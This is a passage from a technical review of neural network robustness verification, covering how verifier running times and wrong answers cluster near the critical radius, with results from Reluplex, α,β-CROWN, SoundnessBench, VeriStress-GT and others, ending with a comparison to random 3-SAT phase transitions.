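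Most of the 80 counterexamples that separate the two tools come from benchmarks designed to be hard for gradient attacks. SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from standard attacks, accounts for 45 of them, and SAT ReLU accounts for 16. Each SAT ReLU network encodes a random logical formula, and a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1 in a way that satisfies the formula. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points with zero volume in the input box. SuperSimple was also penalised for 14 wrong or unsupported answers on SAT ReLU. The proposers of ml4acopf adjusted its perturbation sizes and thresholds until a simple gradient attack failed, but the winner found six violations.

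Gradients help even less when the network contains step functions. In the traffic-sign benchmark, parts of the networks output only 1 or −1, so their true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The winning tool found 36 counterexamples on this benchmark, the second-placed tool 22, and the third-placed tool one.

The running times show a similar gap. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN found each of its 33 counterexamples in 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. Its proofs took from about 2.5 seconds to more than 30, and it failed to answer 40 of the 200 queries within the 100-second limit. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, it refuted each of the 47 violated properties in about half a second or less. Some of its proofs were just as fast, at about 0.26 seconds, but one took 12.9 seconds.

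On Challenging Certified Training, which includes many queries chosen for their long running times, α,β-CROWN took between 1.9 and 55.7 seconds to find each counterexample, but 481 seconds to complete one proof. SuperSimple took 1.8 seconds to find a counterexample for the query that took α,β-CROWN 55.7 seconds. On one violated ACAS Xu property, however, α,β-CROWN needed 0.36 seconds and Bright, another branch-and-bound verifier, needed 48.9 seconds, while SuperSimple gave no answer.

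These times probably make violated queries look easier than they are. If every tool misses a counterexample, the query counts as unanswered, so the hardest violated queries never appear among the SAT times. The competition also does not record how far each radius is from the critical radius ε*. A benchmark with violated queries far above ε* and robust queries just below it would show the same gap in times, even if both kinds were equally hard at equal distances from ε*.

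### Search orders that favour counterexamples

If the attack fails on a violated query, the verifier has to look for a counterexample during branch and bound. Visiting the subproblems in a good order can let it find one while most of the tree is still unexplored. Changing the order alone doesn't reduce the work on a robust query, because the verifier must close every subproblem.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier built on this idea. Oliva ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, using each subproblem's lower bound and depth in the tree. A very negative bound suggests a violation. Depth matters because each split removes some relaxation error, so a negative bound deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real counterexample than an equally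 negative bound near the root.

The worked example for Oliva uses a network with two inputs. The bound on the original query is −2.1, and the first split gives subproblems with bounds of −1.8 and −2.0. A verifier that visits subproblems in the order they were created splits the −1.8 subproblem first and finds a counterexample at the seventh subproblem it examines. Oliva splits the −2.0 subproblem first and finds the same counterexample at the fifth.

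Oliva has a greedy version, which always takes the highest-ranked subproblem, and a version based on simulated annealing, which often tries lower-ranked subproblems early on and less often later. The random choices help when the ranking is misleading. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which also balances promising branches against neglected ones. Zhang and colleagues report cases in which the tree search did not work well but repeated runs of the annealing version found a counterexample.

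Oliva was tested on 690 queries over five networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, and was particularly efficient on violated queries. These figures are maxima, so typical gains are smaller. They still show that the other verifiers searched for a long time on some violated queries even though a much shorter route to a counterexample existed.

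### Whether the asymmetry comes from the attack

A verifier's speed on violated queries could come entirely from the attack it runs first. If so, a verifier without an attack would take as long to refute a property as to prove one. One way to test this is to run a verifier on the changed ten-input network with only the interval bounds from the earlier example and no attack.

At 0.99ε*, this verifier needs 1,013 splits to prove robustness. At 1.01ε*, only one of the 1,024 sign patterns contains a counterexample, and no bound closes a subproblem before the verifier has fixed all ten signs. If the verifier follows one path at a time, it reaches the counterexample after ten splits when it always tries positive inputs first, but reaches it last, after 1,023 splits, when it always tries negative inputs first. So refuting the property can take as much work as proving it on the other side of ε*.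 In the experiments described in the next section, a solver without an attack times out on some violated queries.

The objection is weaker at larger radii. From about 1.11ε* upwards, every sign pattern contains a counterexample. One counterexample is enough to settle the query, so the same verifier needs only ten splits whichever signs it tries first, without relying on an attack.

An attempt at a proof can also find a counterexample, so attack and proof are less separate than the objection assumes. When a verifier minimises its linear lower bound, it finds the input where that bound is lowest and can run the network on it. The branch-and-bound procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe checks such a candidate whenever a bound fails. For the changed network, the straight-line relaxation replaces each input's contribution with 0.05x_i + 0.95ε, which is largest when x_i = ε. The candidate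 is therefore the corner where every input equals ε. At 1.01ε*, a gradient attack finds this corner from an average of one in 1,024 random starts, while the first attempt at a proof finds it in a single pass.

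## Experiments that vary the margin or the radius

The invented networks in the last two sections show how a peak in difficulty can arise, but only measurements can establish whether trained networks have one. Some researchers have kept the input region fixed and varied the lead the property requires, which changes only the margin. Others have varied the radius around a reference input, which changes both the margin and the size of the box. Few experiments of either kind exist, and most had another purpose, such as comparing verifiers.

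### Moving the margin while the box stays fixed

Bunel and colleagues observed the effect of the margin in a set of 27 small networks called PCAMNIST. They reduced each MNIST digit to its first k principal components, the k directions along which the images vary most, and trained networks to classify the digit as odd or even from these k numbers. The base network has ten inputs and four layers of 25 hidden neurons, and it classifies 96% of the test digits correctly. The property to verify is that the odd class's score never exceeds the even class's by more than a chosen amount c. Raising c makes the property easier to satisfy, so the choice of c sets the margin. They used twelve margins: ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1,000 and ±10,000.

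The verifier solves the same kind of minimisation problem here as in a robustness query, although this is not strictly a robustness query because the property does not refer to the class of a particular image. If g(x) is the even score minus the odd score, the lead is g(x) + c, and the margin is c plus the minimum of g.

Changing c adds the same constant to the lead at every input. The weights, the box, the interval of every neuron and the set of unstable neurons stay the same. The relaxation error also stays the same, and every lower bound moves by exactly as much as the margin. A difference in running time between two values of c therefore comes from the margin, not from a looser relaxation.

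For some verifiers, the shape of the resulting curve follows from the algorithm. The branch-and-bound solvers that Bunel and colleagues wrote always work next on the subproblem with the lowest bound. Suppose such a solver ran without stopping until it had found the exact minimum of g. The lowest bound among the open subproblems, L, would rise towards the minimum, while the lowest value found at any tested input, U, would fall towards it. Verification stops this run early:

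- with a proof, once L is above −c
- with a counterexample, once U is below −c.

A larger positive margin puts −c further below the minimum, so L rises past it sooner, and a more negative margin puts −c further above the minimum, so U falls past it sooner. If the solver's rules for splitting and for choosing test inputs do not depend on c, the number of subproblems therefore cannot rise as the margin moves away from zero. For these solvers the experiment measures only how steep the peak is, because the algorithm already guarantees that the number is highest at zero.

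The comparison also included Reluplex, Planet and a mixed-integer solver called MIPplanet, which search differently, so their results are more informative. In the first version, Bunel and colleagues reported similar trends for all the methods and took this as a sign that hard properties are hard in themselves, not just for one solver. In the journal version they wrote "almost all", because MIPplanet behaved inconsistently. They suggest that Gurobi, the commercial solver that MIPplanet uses, may use different strategies for problems of different sizes.

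None of their own solvers used a gradient attack. Some tested random inputs in each subproblem, and others ran the network on the input that minimized the relaxation. Properties that failed by a wide margin were still easy to decide, so the drop in difficulty on the violated side does not depend on gradients. It may depend on the number of input dimensions, since random points cover a ten-dimensional box far better than a 784-dimensional one.

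The evidence is narrow. The warning about the 27 networks applies even more to the margin, because all twelve margins belong to one base network. They are also in units of that network's scores, so a margin of 100 here doesn't show what counts as a small margin elsewhere. The top of the peak was not measured either, because in the first version no solver settled more than half of the PCAMNIST problems within the two-hour limit.

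### A smaller margin experiment on a collision-avoidance network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also varied only the margin in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, although they presented the experiment as a test of parallel computing. They used Reluplex on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, to check whether any class's score could change by t or more when the input moves by up to 0.018. They kept this radius fixed, chose five arbitrary points and tried three values of t. Raising t raises the margin by the same amount. The table gives the running times in seconds when Reluplex checked the possible violations one after another.

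| Point | t = 0.01 | t = 0.02 | t = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (violated) | 7,548 (violated) | 38,161 (holds) |
| 2 | 1,272 (holds) | 989 (holds) | 747 (holds) |
| 3 | 460 (holds) | 480 (holds) | 400 (holds) |
| 4 | 17 (violated) | 774 (holds) | 512 (holds) |
| 5 | 1,479 (holds) | 1,115 (holds) | 934 (holds) |

At point 1, the answer changes between 0.02 and 0.03, and the queries on either side of the change are the two slowest in the table. At point 4, the slowest query is the first one for which the property holds. At the points where the property holds at every margin tested, a larger margin usually shortens the proof modestly. The time falls by 41% at point 2, 37% at point 5 and 13% at point 3. The choice of point affects the time far more. At t = 0.03, point 1 took 95 times as long as point 3.

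The time needed to find a violation can also depend heavily on the order of the search. The violated query that took 7,548 seconds on one machine took 785 seconds, almost ten times less, when Katz and colleagues checked the possible violations on five machines at once. Splitting the same work evenly among five machines would have made it only about five times faster, so the single machine probably spent most of its time ruling out other possible violations before it reached a real one.

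### Radius sweeps with Reluplex

In 2017, Reluplex's developers also varied the radius, again using five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. They ran the usual robustness query at each point for several values of ε. Their results, in seconds, are as follows.

| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 (robust) | 609 (robust) | 24 (violated) | 239 (violated) | 135 (violated) |
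| 2 | 5 (robust) | 57 (robust) | 285 (robust) | 1,167 (robust) | 5,880 (robust) |
| 3 | 1 (robust) | 53 (robust) | 99 (robust) | 436 (robust) | 863 (robust) |
| 4 | 7 (robust) | 656 (robust) | 1,168 (violated) | 977 (violated) | 2 (violated) |
| 5 | 6 (robust) | 221 (robust) | 1,331 (robust) | 4,344 (robust) | 14,560 (robust) |

Points 1 and 4 have critical radii between 0.025 and 0.05, and their query times peak there. The slowest query at point 1 is the last proof below the critical radius, and at point 4 it is the first refutation above it. Refutations at point 4 took up to 1,168 seconds, possibly because Reluplex has no gradient attack and looks for a counterexample by repeatedly repairing an assignment of values that breaks some of the constraints. The refutation times at point 1 rise and then fall as the radius grows, so a single run per query is a noisy measure when the property is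 violated.

At the other three points, the network is robust at every radius tested, so only the rising side of the curve is visible. It rises at every step. At point 5, a tenfold increase in the radius made the proof about 2,400 times slower.

Queries near the critical radius can still be fast if the network is small. Bunel and colleagues also tested 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The properties came from a binary search for the largest region in which the prediction stays the same, so some are extremely close to the point where it changes. Most solvers still settled all of them within about ten seconds. The network has only six inputs and two small hidden layers, so even a full search is short.

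### A finer sweep on MNIST networks

The most detailed sweep around the transition comes from research on warm starts, which reuse information from one query to speed up the next. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary running times for comparison. They used three fully connected MNIST networks and ten random test images, leaving out any image that a network misclassified. For each pair of network and image, they first tried 20 radii, from 0.001 to just under 0.4 in steps of 0.02. They then moved in steps of 0.002 up from the largest radius proved robust and down from the smallest radius with a counterexample, stopping in each direction at the first time-out. Each query had a one-hour limit.

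| Outcome | mnist-net | mnist-net_256x2 | mnist-net_256x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 104 | 118 | 63 |
| Violated | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Time-out | 144 | 138 | 192 |
| Error | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 798 queries, 474 (59%) timed out and only 36 produced a counterexample. Bosman and colleagues report that time-outs were particularly common where the answer changes from robust to violated, which fits a peak in difficulty at the critical radius. But they also report that most of the queries they expected to be violated timed out.

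The search design shows roughly where the time-outs occurred. Each fine search stops at its first time-out, so with at most ten images and two directions, fine searches produce at most 20 time-outs per network. The rest must come from the coarse grid, which has at most 200 queries per network. On mnist-net_256x4 there were no counterexamples to search downwards from, so at most ten time-outs came from fine searches and at least 182 from the coarse grid. This solver therefore timed out on more than 90% of the coarse radii for that network, almost all the way up to 0.4. Its running time rises to the one-hour limit and stays there, rather than falling again above the critical radius.

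The solver, SYMPHONY, is a general-purpose mixed-integer solver. It has no attack stage, which Bosman and colleagues suggest may explain the time-outs. They chose it because its warm-start methods are open to inspection, and they warn that it does not represent the state of the art. It also used looser bounds on the neurons than current verifiers compute. Bunel and colleagues had seen a similar failure with Planet, which does not stop early when it finds a counterexample by chance. Planet solved none of the violated ACAS Xu properties, while their own solvers did very well on them.

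SYMPHONY solved only a few violated queries, but it solved those fairly quickly. In the warm-start comparison on mnist-net_256x2, the average time without a warm start was 142 seconds for pairs of violated queries and 730 seconds for pairs of robust queries. These averages count some queries several times and leave out every time-out. They are consistent with the solver either finding a counterexample early or not finding one within the hour.

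The sweep gives good evidence for the rising side of the peak on three networks. Its evidence for the falling side applies only to the one solver it used, because a verifier that also runs an adversarial attack would probably have refuted many of those queries in seconds.

### Nine radii on 79 networks

The best source for a much larger set of networks is *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* by König, Bosman and colleagues (2024). They collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier research, took 100 images for each, and ran eight complete verifiers with a limit of one hour per query. Their main comparison uses a radius of 0.012, and they repeated it at eight other radii between 0.004 and 0.04.

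At a radius of 0.012, the three verifiers that run on GPUs answered 2,308 of the 2,500 queries on MNIST networks with only ReLUs, and 94% of those answers were proofs of robustness. They answered 2,364 of the 2,500 queries on the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, and 96% of those answers were counterexamples. So this radius is below the critical radius for most of the MNIST queries and above it for most of the CIFAR-10 queries.

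If difficulty peaks at the critical radius, larger radii should make the MNIST queries harder and the CIFAR-10 queries easier. The totals in König and colleagues weakly support this prediction. β-CROWN, a verifier related to α,β-CROWN, solved 90% of the MNIST queries at radius 0.012 and 84% across all nine radii. On CIFAR-10, it solved 73% at 0.012 and 76% across all nine, while BaDNB, the strongest verifier on that dataset, solved 93% and 95%. Four of the nine radii are below 0.012 and four are above it, so these differences only suggest how difficulty varies with the radius.

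Failures in this study are also a poor measure of difficulty. Of the 253 MNIST queries that β-CROWN left unanswered at 0.012, 251 failed because of a software error, not because the search took too long.

The effect of the radius also depended on the verifier. On MNIST, most of the other CPU-based tools clearly outperformed Marabou at small radii, but Marabou matched or outperformed them at large radii. On CIFAR-10, the ranking hardly changed with the radius. The way difficulty varies with the radius may therefore differ between verifiers, even on the same queries.

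### Why a radius sweep is hard to interpret

A larger radius lowers the margin and loosens the relaxation. Below the critical radius, both changes make the query harder, and a radius sweep cannot separate their effects.

For the ten-input network from the earlier sections, in the radius sweep with c = 1, the verifier with interval bounds needs 16 leaves when the margin is 0.4 and 1,024 when it is 0.01, a 64-fold increase. When the radius is fixed at 0.1 and c varies instead, the relaxation error stays at 1.0, and the verifier needs 128 and 1,024 leaves for the same two margins, an eightfold increase. The larger box caused the rest of the growth in the radius sweep.

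On the ACAS Xu network too, proof time may depend more on the radius than on the threshold t. Proofs took hundreds or thousands of times longer as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1, but proof time changed by less than half when only t moved. The comparison is loose, because the threshold varied over only a small range and the two experiments tested different properties.

Above the critical radius, a larger box contains more counterexamples but also has more unstable neurons. An attack usually finds a counterexample more easily as the box grows. For a solver that has to reach the counterexample by branching, the additional unstable neurons may cancel that benefit, which would help explain SYMPHONY's time-outs at very large radii.

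Time-outs hide how high the peak is. Suppose three queries would take half an hour, five hours and 500 hours. With a one-hour limit, they are recorded as half an hour, one hour and one hour, so the peak looks flat. Leaving unsolved queries out of the average hides even more, because it removes the slowest ones. König and colleagues count a time-out as a full hour, but they average only over queries that at least one verifier solved, so a query too hard for every verifier does not affect the average.

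Averaging over inputs can remove the peak. In the Reluplex table, the mean time over the five points rises at every step, from 15 seconds at a radius of 0.01 through 319, 581 and 1,433 to 4,288 seconds at 0.1. Yet the times for points 1 and 4 each peak at or below 0.05. The slow proofs at points 2 and 5, where the critical radius is above 0.1, outweigh the falling times at points 1 and 4. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that larger radii are always harder.

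The choice of radii also matters. The Reluplex sweep has no radius between 0.025 and 0.05, so the true peaks at points 1 and 4 could be much higher than the recorded ones. The fine search by Bosman and colleagues places many queries where difficulty rises toward the transition, but it stops at the first time-out, so it provides almost no data from the peak itself.

### A sweep relative to the critical radius

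None of these experiments plots computation per query against ε/ε*, the radius divided by the input's critical radius. On that scale, the answer changes from robust to violated at 1 for every input, so averaging across inputs at the same ratio doesn't mix easy violated queries with hard robust ones. Such an experiment would test each input at the same ratios, for example 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on the robust side and 1.01, 1.05, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 on the violated side.

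Such an experiment would first need an estimate of ε* accurate to within about 1%. The bounds in the Reluplex table are much looser, and for points 1 and 4 the upper bound is twice the lower one. Steps of 0.002 are also too coarse if the critical radius is around 0.04, because each step is then 5% of the radius. Finding ε* also requires solving queries close to it, so the inputs for which this succeeds will tend to be the easier ones. The experiment would have to report how many inputs it lost this way, or use networks built to have a known critical radius.

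Each query should run with and without an attack. In the runs without one, the verifier should still test the inputs that its relaxation produces. The experiment should record the number of subproblems and the time each takes, because total running time combines the two. Running each query with several random seeds would show how much of the variation on the violated side is due to chance. The share of queries that time out at each fraction is more informative than an average running time that counts each time-out as one hour.

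Testing 100 inputs at the eleven fractions above, in both settings and with three seeds, would require 6,600 queries. If each took no more than an hour, they would take at most 275 days on a single processor core, not counting the search for ε*. König and colleagues used about 16 years of processor time and one year on graphics processors.

A second sweep on the same inputs would keep the radius fixed and add a constant to the score of the correct class, as the PCAMNIST experiment does in effect. If queries are hard because the margin is small, the computation needed per query should peak at zero margin in this sweep too, by a factor similar to that in the first. If most of the difficulty comes from the size of the box, the second peak should be much lower, and without an attack the computation needed in the first sweep could keep rising well beyond ε*.

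## Time-outs and wrong answers at radii just inside or outside the critical value

Very close to the critical radius ε*, a verifier can be wrong as well as slow. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and most solvers accept small violations of their constraints. The answer to the query depends only on the sign of the margin, so these errors rarely matter when the margin is large. When the margin is smaller than the error, the verifier can't reliably determine the sign.

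*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples of rounding. In 32-bit single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while in 64-bit double precision it comes to 1. Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers. There, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come to 0, but reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network's output therefore depends slightly on the order of its additions, which varies between processors and programs.

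### How a tolerance changes the answer

The ten-input network from the earlier sections has a margin of 1 − 10ε and a critical radius of 0.1. Suppose two verifiers are exact except for a small tolerance. The first accepts a counterexample if the lead at that input is at most 0.0001, instead of at most zero. The second accepts a proof if its lower bound on the margin is above −0.0001, instead of above zero.

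| Radius | True margin | True answer | Lenient about counterexamples | Lenient about proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0999 | 0.001 | robust | robust | robust |
| 0.099995 | 0.00005 | robust | violated (wrong) | robust |
| 0.100005 | −0.00005 | violated | violated | robust (wrong) |
| 0.1001 | −0.001 | violated | violated | violated |

The first verifier gives false SAT answers from 0.09999 to 0.1, and the second gives false UNSAT answers from 0.1 to 0.10001. In general, if the margin falls at a rate s as the radius grows, a tolerance τ affects radii within about τ/s of ε*. Here s is 10, so the affected band extends only 0.01% of the critical radius to either side. If s were 1 near the same critical radius, the band would extend 0.1% to either side.

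A stricter verifier could require a bound above 0.0001 for a proof and a lead below −0.0001 for a counterexample. It would make neither mistake, but it would return no answer anywhere in the band. Extra time would not help, because even with the phase of every neuron fixed, the minimum over the remaining linear programs would be too close to zero to meet either threshold.

### Wrong counterexamples from integer solvers

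In a mixed-integer solver, a small tolerance can cause a much larger error. In the encoding from the first section, a variable δ is 0 when a neuron is inactive, and the constraint v ≤ uδ then forces the neuron's output v to zero. Suppose the solver accepts any δ within 0.00001 of a whole number, and the upper bound u is 1,000. The solver can then set δ to 0.00001 and let the inactive neuron output 0.01. If this output enters the lead with a weight of −1, a true margin of 0.004 becomes −0.006, and the solver reports a counterexample that does not exist. Tighter bounds on the neurons reduce both this error and the amount of search.

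This kind of error occurred on the CollisionDetection set, the 500 vehicle-collision properties from the previous section. Bunel and colleagues included a solver called BlackBox, which passes the whole problem to Gurobi without using the network's structure. It returned several incorrect counterexamples, all for properties that really were violated, so its verdicts on those properties were still correct.

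Several other mixed-integer versions made the same mistake. They stopped at the first solution with a lead of zero, and some of those solutions were not real because of the large constants in the constraints. The version that kept minimising until it found a negative lead solved all 500 properties correctly.

### Early attacks on verifiers' arithmetic

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs where rounding would make a proof of robustness wrong. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on Gurobi, on networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images robustly. They kept ε fixed and darkened an image until it was only just robust, so that its critical radius was barely above ε. They searched for two brightness levels less than 10⁻⁷ apart where the verifier proved robustness at one but not at the other.

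They then had the verifier find the input in the box with the smallest lead, and made random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to it until the network misclassified it. The misclassified input was still inside the box, which contradicted the verifier's proof. They tested five ways of computing the same convolution on CPUs and GPUs, and had to search separately for each one because the rounding errors differed.

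Jia and Rinard also found that the solver often became extremely slow as the two brightness levels in the binary search drew together. When it exceeded a time limit, they replaced the binary search with a grid of 16 intervals. This was not a controlled measurement of running time, but the queries were much closer to the boundary than those in the radius sweeps.

Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could also exploit numerical errors inside the mixed-integer solver, as Szász and colleagues recount. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Their computed output can differ from the exact output by any amount. Choosing a radius well below ε* therefore protects against ordinary rounding in a trained network, but not against someone who designs the network to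 exploit rounding errors.

### Queries with a critical radius computed in advance

Wrong answers near ε* usually go undetected in benchmarks because nobody knows the right ones. Troxell and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with VeriStress-GT, a program that generates queries with known answers. One of its nine construction methods computes the critical radius directly. For each rival class k, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change in the input that makes k's score equal to the correct class's. ε* is the size of the smallest such change across all rivals, and the query radius is a chosen fraction of ε*.

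The 31 generated queries are all robust. They use networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each. Five verifiers had 600 seconds per query. The server had no graphics processor, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. The average times include time-outs.

| Verifier | Correct answers out of 31 | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 126.9 |
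| nnenum | 24 | 136.1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242.4 |
| Marabou | 19 | 228.9 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 98.9 |

If all 12 of α,β-CROWN's failures ran to the 600-second limit, its 19 proofs took about 17 seconds each on average. PyRAT also failed 12 times, but its average time is too low for more than five of those failures to have reached the limit, so at least seven ended early without an answer.

These totals do not show how difficulty changes near ε*, because the published results do not separate the queries by fraction of ε*. The radii range from 0.5ε* to at least 0.9999ε*, and the networks also vary in size, so the failures could be concentrated among the queries closest to ε*, the largest networks, or both. A breakdown by fraction would be the closest result yet to a sweep relative to the critical radius.

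Over the 225 queries from the nine methods, Marabou returned five false SAT answers, NeuralSAT two, nnenum one, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors mainly to numerical tolerances, and report that a radius of 0.999ε* led several verifiers to give false SAT answers. The known answers can also be wrong, because the mixed-integer solvers used to compute ε* usually work in floating point too. At 0.9999ε*, an error of one part in 10,000 in the computed ε* would be enough to make the label wrong.

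### A false proof with a different cause

Troxell and colleagues also tested radii slightly above ε*, where every query has a counterexample and the correct answer is always SAT. One verifier returned false UNSAT answers because of a logic error, not rounding. A counterexample can be classified as any of the rival classes, so the verifier has to check each class and answer SAT if a counterexample exists for any of them. An early stage of this verifier appeared to return only the result for the last class it checked. Its developers have since fixed the error.

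Queries just above ε* are good for exposing this mistake because usually only the nearest rival can win at that radius. With four rivals, the faulty check gives the wrong answer unless the nearest one comes last. At a much larger radius, the last rival can often win too, so the faulty check correctly returns SAT despite the mistake. An attack is also more likely to find a counterexample before the faulty stage runs.

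### Whether closeness to the boundary explains the time-outs

Troxell and colleagues describe each query with a five-part difficulty profile:

- the minimum margin, estimated as the lowest lead among sampled inputs
- the relative gap, which is the difference between that margin and the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the margin
- the share of neurons that are unstable
- local complexity, the logarithm of the number of distinct gradients among the sampled inputs
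- effective dimension, the number of inputs over which the gradient is spread.

Only the minimum margin is meant to measure closeness to a violation, but Troxell and colleagues use other measures to explain particular time-outs. In a set of MNIST queries, the last 16 have relative gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, and they suggest that loose bounds are the main obstacle. In another set, oval21, queries 10 to 16 all have an effective dimension above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on time-outs when the effective dimension was small.

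The margin can still matter. Sampling can miss the small region where the lead is lowest, and margins are hard to compare between networks. The relative gap also depends on the margin. If the margin estimate were exact, the gap would equal the relaxation error divided by the margin, and a single pass would succeed whenever this ratio was below 1. In the ten-input example with interval bounds, the ratio is 4 at 0.8ε* and 99 at 0.99ε*. A very large relative gap can therefore come from a loose bound, a thin margin or both.

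Verifiers can also time out on queries that are not close to a critical radius. VeriStress-GT includes a family of 46 convolutional networks in which the correct class wins for every possible input, so there is no finite critical radius. α,β-CROWN still failed to prove 10 of the queries on these networks, and nnenum failed on 15. The networks contain pairs of ReLUs with closely linked outputs, and a relaxation that treats the two separately can produce a negative bound. In another family, the guaranteed margins go down to 0.0001, yet all five verifiers proved all 50 queries.

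An experiment on polynomial networks isolates the effect of distance better. These networks raise each hidden neuron's input to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. Troxell and colleagues placed each reference input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary and chose a radius slightly below 0.02. They ran α,β-CROWN on five queries for each setting, with a 300-second limit. All the networks in this table use the tenth power.

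| Radius | Share of the distance to the known point | Proofs | Average time per proof (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 75% | 5 of 5 | 7.9 |
| 0.019 | 95% | 4 of 5 | 6.6 |
| 0.0199 | 99.5% | 1 of 5 | 7.9 |

Between the last two rows, the radius grows by less than 5% but the number of proofs falls from four to one. The larger box alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop. The completed proofs took no longer than before, so on these queries the verifier either found a proof within seconds or didn't find one.

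Raising the power had a similar effect at a fixed radius of 0.015. α,β-CROWN proved all five queries with the 16th power but only two of five with the 22nd. Both the distance to the boundary and the shape of the function therefore affect difficulty, though the evidence is thin, with five queries per setting. The answers are also less certain than for the other families, because the check for a closer boundary point was a numerical search from 50 random starts.

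### Counterexamples planted at the edge of the box

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested queries for which a counterexample exists. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept a planted counterexample only if an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks both failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples.

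The method probably produces queries that are only just violated. Each coordinate of a planted counterexample differs from the reference input by between 98% and 100% of ε. If 25 coordinates are drawn uniformly from that range, the largest difference averages 99.9% of ε. Unless a closer counterexample exists, the radius is therefore only slightly above ε*. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input in two networks. It averaged 0.00026 in the network with a radius of 0.5 and 0.00073 in the one with a radius of 0.2.

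The verifiers left most of these queries unanswered within the limit of 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also returned false proofs on two networks with average pooling, because a library they share treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped. The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs on one network with a smooth activation function and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

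No verifier returned a false proof on the 137 planted counterexamples in ReLU networks without pooling or attention. Rounding was unlikely to cause one, because training aimed to make the wrong class lead by about 0.01 at the planted point, far more than a typical tolerance. SoundnessBench therefore mainly tests for programming errors, and current tools still sometimes fail it. In the 2026 competition's version, Ladner and colleagues recorded eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

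### Answers that are correct up to a tolerance

Competition organizers have to decide how to treat a counterexample that works on one machine and narrowly fails on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 entries with and without a tolerance, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two scorings. A tolerance on the constraints can make a robust query count as violated. Ladner and colleagues point out that a proof and a counterexample for the same query could then both be correct.

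The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the box. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can no longer be used to penalise another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers to a borderline query.

A verifier could use a similar rule and guarantee a correct answer only when the margin is more than τ away from zero. Limited precision would then be enough, provided the total numerical error stayed below τ. A verifier that splits the input box could also stop sooner. In the two-input example from the section on proof length, it has to keep halving a corner of the box as the margin shrinks, but with a tolerance it could stop once the relaxation error there was below τ.

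A tolerance saves much less work for a verifier that splits on neurons. At 0.99ε*, the ten-input network with interval bounds needs ten splits on every path. After nine, the bound is −0.089, so the tolerance would have to be at least 0.089 to remove the last split and halve the tree. With that tolerance, the verifier could declare the network robust at radii almost 9% above ε*. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows for rounding errors but leaves the tree the same size.

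Such a rule also means that a proof no longer guarantees robustness, because the verifier could answer UNSAT when a real counterexample exists. If safety matters more than completeness, the verifier can apply the tolerance in one direction only and require a margin above τ for every proof. In the ten-input network with τ = 0.0001, this would lose only the proofs at radii from 0.09999 to 0.1.

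## How far the comparison with satisfiability phase transitions holds

By the early 1990s, computer scientists had found a similar peak in difficulty among random logical formulas. Formulas with very few or very many constraints were usually easy to solve, and the hard ones clustered where the chance that a solution exists falls from nearly one to nearly zero. Researchers call this fall a phase transition, after the abrupt changes physicists study in matter. The critical radius ε* resembles this transition in several ways, but a robustness query is even closer to another problem from the same research, which asks whether an optimisation problem has a solution within a given bound.

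### Random 3-SAT and its threshold

A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and is satisfied when at least one of the three holds. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", for example, fails only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. The formula is SAT if some assignment satisfies every clause, and UNSAT if none does. In a random formula, the three variables in each clause are picked at random, and each is negated with probability one half.

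The ratio m/n measures how constrained the formula is. Almost all large random formulas are satisfiable below a ratio of about 4.26 and almost none are above it, with the change becoming sharper as n grows. The 4.26 estimate comes from experiments and calculations. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) gives the much wider limits that mathematicians had proved by then, from 3.003 to 4.598.

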